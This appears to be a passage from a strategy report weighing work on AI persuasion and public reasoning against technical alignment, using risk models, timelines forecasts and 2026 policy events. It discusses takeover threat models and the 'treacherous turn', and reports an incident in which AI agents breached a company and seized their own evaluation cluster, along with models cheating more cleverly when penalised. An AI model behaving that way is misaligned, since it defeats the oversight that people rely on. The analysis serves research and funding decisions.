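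This is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people who understand a danger will act on it. Two companies might both know that racing is reckless and still race, because each expects the other to. They would then need an agreement that both could check, as well as good advice. But the argument shows that work on public reasoning should get credit for more than the persuasion disasters it prevents.

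### The argument for waiting

Ten people working for five years on defences against AI persuasion would do about 100,000 hours of work. If alignment succeeds, a company or government might later run 100,000 AI researchers at once, who could do the same work in an hour. If alignment fails, a misaligned AI may take over, and the defences will hardly matter. Either way, the ten people would do more good by working on alignment, which has to succeed before anyone can trust the AI researchers.

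The argument can enter the formula for marginal value at several points. It can lower the estimate of how neglected persuasion is, on the grounds that a huge amount of AI labour will join the field later. It can also lower the estimate of the problem's importance, by counting only the harm done before that labour arrives. Making both adjustments would count the same future labour twice.

Finnveden thinks the argument is good but not overwhelming, and he gives four replies. The first is that AI may become very persuasive before it becomes good at working out what to do about persuasion. One reason to expect this order is that feedback on persuasion comes within minutes, while finding out whether a policy protected public debate takes years. AI already beats expert human persuaders in text conversations, but no comparable result exists for AI that designs defences.

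The order matters only if serious harm happens in the gap. A society might get through a six-month gap with little permanent damage, but governments could also be deciding how to handle AI during those months.

His second reply is that some things take calendar time however much thinking is available. Even with excellent AI advice, the world's nations might be unable to agree on a form of global governance in less than a month. Similarly, a hundred thousand AI researchers could analyse a year-long trial of a slanted assistant faster, but the trial would still take a year. This reply is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on any guess about what AI will be able to do.

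The third reply is that whoever starts first gains an audience, because people trust a source with a long record of being right, and that record takes years to build. Finnveden gives a related reason to start early, which he calls a "veil of ignorance". Today neither of a country's main parties knows whether a careful AI analysis of immigration or the minimum wage will favour its position, so both might agree to give weight to a method that looks fair. Once the results are known, the losing side has a reason to reject the method.

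The fourth reply is that expectations affect what people do now. Powerful people may join a coalition to bring about a broadly acceptable future if they believe one is possible, but they may grab what power they can if they have no idea what will happen. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and a published plan might reassure only people who were already inclined to cooperate.

The argument for waiting is also weaker than it seems, because it applies to alignment too. If AI systems that are safe enough to use can do alignment research, human work today on the parts they could do is just as replaceable. Humans would still have to do the work needed before anyone can trust such systems. A fair comparison would therefore cover only the urgent part of each problem. The second half of the argument also has a gap, because better public reasoning could help prevent alignment from failing.

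### What becomes scarce when research is cheap

Forethought argues that the main obstacle to AI for epistemics will change once AI does much of the research. About two years before its analysis, the main obstacle was that language models weren't good enough. Now many useful tools could run on existing models, and the main obstacle is that nobody has put in the effort to build them. Once AI can build them, effort will be plentiful and other things will limit progress.

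AI tools for improving public reasoning depend on computing power, adoption, and a way to check whether their answers are true. The need for computing power gives an advantage to whoever has the most money, and a tool helps only if people use it. Developers can have people judge the answers, but human judgement will become relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper, and it may not be reliable at all for philosophical questions.

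A fact-checking program that takes a small team two years to write may become obsolete once the next model can write a better one in an afternoon. In a 2024 essay, Finnveden therefore recommends work that more computing power won't make unnecessary and that companies have no commercial reason to do. A record of how experts reached difficult decisions meets both criteria, as does a method for finding which kinds of argument lead people to the truth.

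Trust lock-in, in which people come to depend on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, also affects what to do first. Forethought describes two ways it could happen. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that only looks neutral. More probably, a mediocre tool could gain users early because it was the only one available, then keep them by praising itself and disparaging its rivals.

If careful developers wait until their tools are good, a careless developer's tool will be first. Early work is therefore most valuable where lost trust is hard to win back and there is some way to show that a tool deserves trust. Without a way to show this, an early success could be a mistake, because people might come to trust a tool that doesn't deserve it. The difference is clearest in the three examples that Forethought compares.

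| Kind of tool | Can people check the answers? | Main danger | Most useful early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, when the events happen | Small by comparison | Collecting data with reliable dates |
| Tracking misinformation | Partly | People trust the wrong tool and can't easily leave it | Starting open tools that outsiders can inspect |
| Conceptual research | Hardly at all | Convincing but wrong ideas | Finding ways to test and train for truth |

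**Forecasting** needs the least help. A forecaster with a good record can displace a popular one that keeps being wrong, so people are less likely to stay with a bad tool they trusted early on. Investors and companies also want good forecasts and will pay for them, but they may neglect the data. To test a model on events from 2025, researchers need one that has seen nothing written later, because even one later article can reveal the answer. Finnveden suggests that if dating all the existing text proves too hard, developers should at least record the date of everything they collect from now on.

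**Misinformation tracking** is more urgent. A tool that most people trusted to decide which claims are true would have enormous influence. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. They may soon lose this advantage, because automation will make computing power more important, and irresponsible organisations can buy that just as easily. To keep these tools worthy of trust, Forethought wants outsiders to be able to audit how they work, so that people can settle disputes about them by looking at the evidence. An organisation that can't afford to build a leading tool could still test other people's and publish the results.

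People are poor judges of **conceptual research**, such as work on what makes a being conscious, so it would be a mistake to get many of them to rely on a tool for it early. Research on how to train and test such tools should begin now, because nobody yet knows what a solution looks like.

### What to do early and what to leave

A task should therefore start now if extra labor can't speed it up, if starting later would lose something that can't be recovered, or if it determines whom people trust.

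| Task | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long trials of slanted assistants | Now | More researchers can't make the year shorter |
| Measuring how well people reason without AI | Now | People who rarely use AI may become hard to find |
| Dating new training data | Now | Dates are difficult to reconstruct |
| Independent testing of assistants | Now | A reputation for fairness takes years to earn |
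| Rules for AI advice to governments | Now | Agreement is easier before anyone knows whom the advice favours |
| Simple, open misinformation trackers | Now | Early users shape which tools others trust |
| Advanced versions of those trackers | Later | Better models will make them cheap to build |
| Detailed policy analysis | Mostly later | AI will do it faster, except where a decision is close |
| Wide reliance on AI for moral questions | Later | Nobody can yet tell good answers from persuasive ones |

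Measuring people's unaided reasoning deserves more attention than it gets. To know in 2035 whether a decade of AI assistants has weakened people's judgement, researchers will need a baseline from before the assistants were widely used, and each year of delay makes that baseline worse. *Architecting Trust* proposes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. These could also provide a comparison group, though people who chose to join one might already differ from everyone else.

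Most of the tasks marked "now" need few people, and many of those people would not otherwise do technical alignment work. They include experimental psychologists, lawyers, auditors and officials who know how to set up an agency. The argument for waiting is therefore strong against moving hundreds of alignment researchers to work on persuasion risks, but weak against hiring a few dozen specialists from elsewhere.

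Year-long trials need to start now, but funders can save some of their money for later. If computing power becomes the main cost of good epistemic tools, a foundation that spends its whole budget on programmers now will have nothing left when the same sum could buy far more. It could instead pay for the trials, the records and the first independent testers now, and save the rest for computing once AI can build the tools.

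## How the ranking depends on how hard alignment is

Protecting public reasoning does no good in a future where misaligned AI has already taken control. Harder alignment can therefore make work on persuasion less valuable, but very hard alignment could also make it more valuable. A small model shows when the first effect holds and why the second is possible.

### A model with two dangers

Let p be the chance of misaligned takeover, and let q be the chance that damaged public reasoning ruins the future if there is no takeover. If we ignore every other danger and treat both outcomes as total losses, the chance of a good outcome is:

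(1 − p) × (1 − q)

With p at 10% and q at 5%, this is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

Lowering q by one percentage point raises the chance of a good outcome by (1 − p) points, because it helps only in futures without a takeover. Lowering p by one point raises that chance by (1 − q) points. If p rises from 10% to 90%, the gain from lowering q by a point falls from 0.9 points to 0.1, while the gain from lowering p by a point stays the same.

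This is why MacAskill conceded that his case for new problem areas may look very weak to people who think takeover very likely. But in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he adds that several people with much higher estimates than his agree, to varying degrees, that these areas matter. Their agreement is less surprising under the model, where the value of reducing q is severely discounted only when takeover is close to certain. Someone who puts p at 50% should still value a one-point reduction in q a little more than half as much as someone who puts p at 10%.

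The comparison changes faster if a project removes a fixed share of a danger than if it removes a fixed number of points. The table shows the effect of cutting either danger by a tenth, with q at 5%.

| Chance of takeover (p) | Gain from cutting p by a tenth (points) | Gain from cutting q by a tenth (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.095 | 0.495 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 19 |
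| 90% | 8.55 | 0.05 | 171 |

As takeover risk rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio grows 81-fold, because there is nine times as much takeover risk to remove and each percentage-point reduction in q is worth a ninth as much.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar model but argues against concentrating on survival. It multiplies "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best feasible. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. But Flourishing is this low because it covers every way the future could fall short of the best feasible one. Damaged reasoning is only one of these, so Flourishing of 10% doesn't imply that q is 90%.

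The two dangers are probably related, though both models are simplest if they aren't. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and a Flourishing score of 19%, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and a score of 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth, on average, 1.9% of the best feasible one, rather than the 10% given by weighting the two scores equally.

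Shah similarly discounted work on persuasion because a society that falls for propaganda has probably mishandled other dangers too. Forethought's example shows that this reasoning can also apply to preventing takeover, so it doesn't clearly favour either kind of work.

### How better public reasoning could prevent a takeover

So far the model leaves out the possibility that damaged reasoning slows society's response to other dangers. Better reasoning lowers p as well as q if it helps people notice that an AI system is dangerous and agree to hold it back.

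When p is high, even a small effect of this kind outweighs everything else that work on public reasoning achieves. With p at 90% and q at 5%, the chance of a good outcome is 9.5%. Reducing q to zero would raise it by 0.5 percentage points, while cutting p by a single point would raise it by 0.95. With p at 10%, reducing q to zero would raise it by 4.5 points, and matching that gain would require cutting p by almost five points.

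Events in the United States in 2026 suggest that this coordination channel exists but is weak. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, alarmed national security officials. The White House, which had fought AI regulation, began to consider a formal government review of new models, according to The Week's *AI*. A draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Trump dropped the order at the last minute in May, reportedly after a call from his former AI adviser David Sacks.

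The alarmed officials then won a partial victory when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, persuaded Trump to sign a slimmed-down version, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. But The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* calls his June order on AI cybersecurity "largely toothless".

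Nearly eight in ten Americans wanted the development of powerful AI slowed or halted, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*, so a lack of public concern doesn't explain this outcome. Trump dismissed the worries as a hoax, though some of his closest aides understood the risks. Those aides lost most of the argument to a few people with direct access to the president and, in several cases, a financial interest in AI, and better fact-checking tools wouldn't have changed that.

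Voters may have more influence over Congress. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, Democrats were demanding regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Democrats won both houses in November. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that safety bills will gain momentum, though most would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president could veto them.

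The election also showed that public concern can easily be directed at the wrong target. Voters in ten states decided ballot questions on data centers, and in 44 of the 45 with complete counts they backed restrictions or rejected new projects. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that the campaigns were mostly about noise, utility bills and the environment, and that the restrictions may do little about catastrophic risk. Companies can build elsewhere or improve their algorithms without new data centers. Alarm alone therefore doesn't make takeover less likely, which is a reason to want voters who can tell which measures would reduce that risk.

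The main objection to counting this channel is that it improves safety only indirectly. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover could pay for alignment research or help draft a safety bill. A better fact-checker reduces the risk only if people use it, change their minds about AI, put pressure on politicians and get a law that works. The officials who changed their minds in the spring did so because of what a new model could do, and nobody had improved their reasoning first.

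Alignment research can also supply evidence of that kind. Researchers deliberately create misaligned models, called "model organisms", so that they can study them safely. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. In his November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says this work is critical partly because it can convince the rest of the world that the hard problems are real. Technical work should therefore get some of the credit for better coordination.

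The objection is strong against general projects, such as teaching schoolchildren to spot fake videos, but weaker against projects that help a few people make a particular decision. Paul Christiano, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Independent testers whom both parties trust would help with that, as would prompt incident reports. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Many people would call this AI governance rather than work on public reasoning, so how much the channel adds to the case for persuasion work depends partly on how the work is classified.

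The model also implies, uncomfortably, that misleading the public could improve the chance of a good outcome if takeover is likely enough. Suppose a misleading campaign frightened people into supporting a slowdown, cutting p by one point but raising q from 5% to 10%. The chance of a good outcome would rise by about 0.4 points if p is 90%, but fall by about 3.6 points if p is 10%. Anyone tempted by such a campaign would need to be very sure that takeover was likely. They would also need to be sure that nobody would find them out, because people who learned that they had been misled would be slower to believe the next warning.

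### Easy, middling and very hard alignment

The difficulty of alignment affects both p and how far extra technical work can lower p, and the second effect makes the ranking change direction.

Hubinger's essay uses a scale of alignment difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. At the bottom, alignment is trivial. Above that, it is like the steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error, and then like the Apollo programme, which took a huge, concentrated effort. At the top, it is like P versus NP, a question in theoretical computer science that has remained unsolved despite decades of work.

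If alignment is easy, companies will mostly solve it while developing their products. Extra research then adds little, because someone would soon find the same solution without it. Takeover is also unlikely in this case, so work on public reasoning keeps almost its full value. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds a view of this kind. He thinks fears of takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger, because AI will "mediate all of our information diet", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

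Extra technical work matters most if alignment is moderately hard. In that case, a solution exists but companies won't find it in time through ordinary product development, so another good research team could determine whether it is found in time. Hubinger thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program.

If alignment is very hard, another alignment team probably won't change the outcome, because nobody will find a solution before companies build systems they can't control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI takeover, holds this view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

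A slowdown could turn a very hard alignment problem into a moderately hard one, but it would take a great deal of collective judgement. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team that he discusses with Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to a verifiable ban on letting AI rapidly improve itself. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent solving alignment. Technical work is still essential in this plan, but it needs the extra years that the agreement provides.

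The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate the three cases. It assumes that the same amount of extra effort goes into either field, that q starts at 5%, and that work on public reasoning lowers q by half a percentage point in every case.

| | Easy | Middling | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover (p) | 2% | 30% | 90% |
| Points that technical work takes off p | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
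| Points that work on public reasoning takes off p | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total gain from technical work** | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| **Total gain from work on public reasoning** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Work on public reasoning does more good than technical work when alignment is easy or very hard, and less when alignment is moderately hard. When alignment is easy, most of the benefit of public reasoning work comes from lowering q, while in the very hard case nearly all of it comes from making takeover less likely.

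Someone who thinks alignment is easy should care about AI companions that slowly change their users' values, or about how a society can keep the ability to correct its mistakes, while someone who thinks it is very hard should care about whether a few governments can recognise a dangerous system and agree to stop it. A funder who supports "epistemics" in general might therefore pay for projects that don't fit their own view of how hard alignment is.

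In the very hard case, the ranking depends on the coordination channel. If work on public reasoning lowered p by only 0.1 points there, its total gain would be about 0.15 points, and technical work would rank slightly higher. The two would rank equally if the reduction in p were about 0.15 points. No one has measured an effect that small, and the events of 2026 are consistent with a larger or smaller reduction.

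### Opinion and evidence in late 2026

Some researchers have become much less worried about alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

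People who expect alignment to be fairly easy have some good evidence. Researchers once doubted that AI could learn human values, but language models learn a lot about them from human writing. AI has also improved in many small steps, so developers can find a problem in one model and fix it in the next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems has worked better than he expected.

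Hubinger used to think there was a 5–10% chance that simply training larger models to predict text would cause catastrophic misalignment, but by November 2025 he had lowered his estimate to 1–5%. He considered most current models "pretty well aligned". But he had always been more worried about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as the head of a company does. This training may reward seeking power, because money and influence help with almost any such goal. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this kind of training would cause a catastrophe, and he thought developers had barely begun using it.

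He also argued that supervision has been easy so far because people can still read what a model did and see whether it was bad. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed that the hard parts remain untested. They argued that today's systems already show that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation, and that training selects for power-seeking too weakly to overcome a mostly harmless starting point.

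The security incidents of 2026 have made the harder cases look more likely. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, they also took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

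Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same incident. It blames developers for training models on crude measures such as task completion and user approval, and proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game and limiting models to narrower jobs. It finds no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. Both explanations start from models that chase high scores, but they differ over whether developers can fix this with better scoring or more capable models will always find ways around it.

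Christiano expects better scoring to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In 2023 he guessed about 50% for a world with no policy effort, which is a closer comparison than the 22% he also gave that year. He hopes the real chance is much lower than a coin flip, though he still calls the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

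Several people who disagree about the technical problem agree that the outcome depends on how hard society tries. Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. These views suggest that the coordination channel matters even if alignment is only moderately hard, since a known solution doesn't help if companies don't apply it.

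Opinion in late 2026 therefore covers all three cases, and no experiment has settled which is right. An overall estimate of p can't settle the ranking either, because it can hide which cases someone thinks are likely. Someone who thinks the three cases in the last table are equally likely has an average p of about 41%, and would gain nearly the same on average from technical work (about 0.7 points) as from work on public reasoning (about 0.8). Someone who is sure that alignment is middling has a p of 30%, and would gain more than twice as much from technical work as from work on public reasoning. To use a researcher's estimate in a ranking, a funder would also have to ask how much of the risk more research could remove.

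## How the ranking depends on timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines (when AI matches human experts) and takeoff speed (how quickly it then goes far beyond them) both affect how much harm persuasive AI could do before far more capable systems arrive. If AI matches experts in 2028 and takes ten years to go far beyond them, timelines are short but takeoff is slow. Timelines would be long and takeoff fast if AI instead matched experts in 2045 and went far beyond them within three months.

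If human-level AI arrives later, takeoff will probably be slower. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on building chip factories, which takes years. Second, if improvements in AI are hard to find, progress will be slow both before and after AI reaches human level.

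### When persuasion is a separate threat

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes writes that persuasion would matter as a separate threat if persuasive AI arrives well before AI that can plan strategically, or if people solve alignment while they are still easy to mislead.

In the first situation, persuasive AI can shape society for a while before anything more dangerous exists. In Barnes's account, this period ends when the future comes to depend mostly on whether people have solved alignment. By then, AI systems can plan across many kinds of activity over several months, well enough to do 90% of a chief executive's job. They are also either widely used or superhuman in some strategically important field, such as hacking. Barnes counts persuasive AI as early enough if it arrives at least a year before AI that can plan this well.

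She thought such a lead was plausible because persuasion is easier to learn than strategy. Feedback comes quickly, since even the other person's tone gives an early sign of success, and a model can copy skilled human persuaders. A system learning to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for years.

Barnes assumed that someone would spend about $100 million on developing persuasion technology, but still thought each kind would probably not get a one-year lead. She put the chance at 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% each for a moderately competent companion and a moderately competent assistant, though she called the numbers "very made-up".

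A one-year lead may be too short to change a society. Barnes expected persuasive AI to take several years to spread and take effect, and concluded that it matters in this way only if takeoff is fairly slow. The table illustrates this with invented dates. In each case, a companion that passes her test goes on sale, and another 10% of a country's population starts using it each year.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Later, fast takeoff |
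|---|---|---|---|
| Companion goes on sale | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2045 |
| AI can plan over months | January 2035 | July 2028 | July 2046 |
| Share of people using the companion by then | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| Average use by then, across the whole population | 3.2 years | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

All three cases meet the one-year condition. The slow takeoff's window is only about five times as long as the fast one's, but it gives people about 28 times as much exposure, because more people have started using the companion and the early users have had it for longer. Moving both dates to the 2040s doesn't change exposure, since only the gap between them matters.

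Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* makes a similar comparison for AI in general. It gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The post predicts that the earlier AI will take longer than that to spread through society, so in most of its imagined futures, superhuman AI arrives before the earlier AI has finished spreading.

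The weak point in this argument is that persuasive AI may start with many existing users. Barnes wrote before ChatGPT was released, and more than a billion people now use AI. If half the people in the table's country already used an assistant, and a software update made it as persuasive as the companion, average use would reach nine months by July 2028, even in the fast takeoff. People would still need time to learn to trust it.

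The window doesn't matter in the second situation, where people solve alignment but can still be misled, because the constitutional convention could follow bad advice from obedient AI systems after a takeoff of any speed. A fast takeoff might even make this mistake more likely, because delegates would have less time to deliberate and would depend more on advice they couldn't check. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reasonably stop worrying about AI companions that change a society over decades, but still has to worry about the convention.

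### Longer timelines, slower takeoff and less concern about alignment

Kokotajlo wrote in a 2020 post on persuasion tools that, other things being equal, readers should be more enthusiastic than he was about investigating these tools if, compared with him, they thought alignment was less important, expected AI to take longer, or thought a fast takeoff was less likely.

The case for working on AI persuasion and public reasoning is stronger for people who are less worried about alignment, because they expect more futures in which humans stay in control and can still make terrible choices. Other things being equal, longer timelines also strengthen the case, because they give the tools more years to improve and researchers more years to finish their studies. A slower takeoff extends the time available for both. But longer timelines also give other people time to take up the problem, which would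 make it less neglected.

The same reasoning implies that anyone whose timelines have shortened should have become less interested in persuasion tools. Kokotajlo's timelines have shortened a great deal during 2026, but the tools have also become much better than they were in 2020, so his shorter timelines alone don't determine how interested he should be now.

Much of the early case for alignment assumed a very fast takeoff. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected AI to become superintelligent through a sudden jump in ability. Three of his main claims depend on that jump. The first is that a single system could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The second is that developers couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, because they couldn't recover from the first serious failure. The third is that an AI could behave well while weak, then turn on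 people once it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

Gradual progress weakens all three claims. A system that is only slightly ahead has rivals that could help contain it. Developers can learn from failures that do limited damage, and an AI that isn't yet very good at hiding its goals may reveal them. Paul Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a jump but still saw misalignment as the main source of danger. They argued that companies might spread badly aligned systems throughout the economy, and that human values would then gradually lose influence.

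If people lose control of AI gradually, alignment failure has more in common with the decline of public reasoning. Over twenty years, voters and officials would have many chances to notice and respond, but an AI that reassures them could make them miss every one. A public that can recognise warnings and act on them is therefore more valuable when AI progress is gradual.

But gradual progress can also be fast. Suppose AI makes ten years' worth of progress in one year through hundreds of small improvements. A parliament that takes two years to pass a law would still be debating its first response at the end of that year.

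### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers studied Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. They saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but weren't confident of this.

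This matters for takeoff speed as well as timelines, because AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the gap between human-level and far more capable systems. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, had not expected so much acceleration so soon. Its most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

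Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had also moved his median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move this much within a year could move back just as quickly, so a funder shouldn't base a whole strategy on the latest one.

Outsiders also can't check the evidence behind the November change. Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful from the published report, saying the material could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, most think such extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

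Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks the disagreement among experts is a reason to plan for a wide range of dates rather than settle on one. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives his own range for "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers superintelligence in 2027 a serious possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline.

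| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| A commenter on Ord's essay | 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years, 50% within five |
| Ord | Even odds of transformative AI by 2038; 10% chance within three years and 10% chance that it takes over a century |
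| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | About 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert; even odds of full automation by 2040 |

Erdil gave these figures in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27. Ord cites an older Erdil median of 2045 for automating all remote work, so Erdil's date for full automation has also moved earlier. The forecasters are predicting different events, which explains some of the spread. But someone who accepts the forecast by Lifland and colleagues has about a year to prepare for events that Erdil thinks are more likely than not to be over a decade away.

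### Whether the window has opened

The period of highly competent AI persuasion has not begun, since AI in the published experiments falls well short of getting a forewarned stranger to trust it more than any other source.

The window for moderately competent persuasion has probably opened, at least for assistants. Today's assistants give reliable everyday advice and summarise the news, though nobody has measured whether a typical user would come to trust one more than friends. The evidence is less certain for companions. Some users have clearly formed strong bonds with them, but these people chose to use a companion and may not be typical.

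How long the window stays open depends on when AI can plan over months. METR tracks a related measure, a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

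Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes a little over four doublings, so if the trend continued, models would get there in about 15 months, or early 2028. Moderately competent assistants would have a lead of just over a year if they arrived in late 2026, and longer if they arrived earlier. This would meet Barnes's condition but leave society little time to change.

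The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate an error that large would move the 2028 date by only about four months.

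A bigger problem is that performance on tasks with checkable answers is a poor guide to performance in a chief executive's job. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits Wei Dai's worry about AI and philosophy.

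AI also does worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By this measure, the time horizon is around three hours rather than 27. Starting from three hours would delay reaching 500 hours by almost a year, even if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months.

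Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI agents can complete won't keep doubling that fast on real work. Using OpenAI's data, Naam finds that the length of task its agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and the same agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% in March. But real work is closer to what Barnes had in mind, so her window may extend well beyond 2028.

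Barnes's closing condition also requires that systems able to plan over months be in wide use or superhuman in an important field. That part will be easy to meet once such a system arrives. A company with hundreds of millions of users could put it into wide use within days, so the window could close much faster than it opened.

### Which timelines deserve the most effort

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argues that work on his neglected areas, which include persuasion, is more valuable if timelines are longer or takeoff is slower. He accepts that it is less valuable if AI arrives within about three years, but says it would still have some value. This is his reply to the argument that everyone should concentrate on the shortest plausible timelines because they leave the least time to prepare and carry a high risk of takeover.

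He also doubts that effort achieves the most in worlds with short timelines. With more time, a movement can keep growing and people can learn which plans are good. A very quick transition will be chaotic and therefore harder to steer. It also leaves more ways for the future to be ruined even if a takeover is avoided, so avoiding one does less good.

Two Forethought researchers tried to quantify that last point by estimating how good the future would be, assuming no takeover, if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated 2035 best, one at about 30% better than 2027 and the other at about 50%. They think a very early date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize control, and a very late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should focus on the 2027 timeline only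 if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

Forethought thinks that people who already know the field and can start immediately may well meet this condition. Their work against takeover probably achieves most if AI is only a few years away, while donors may do better to focus on dates closer to 2035, when there will be more good projects to fund. Work on how good the future is without a takeover, including protecting public reasoning, probably achieves most if AI is more than ten years away, mainly because humans are then more likely to avoid takeover. The researchers stress that their estimates are rough and that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

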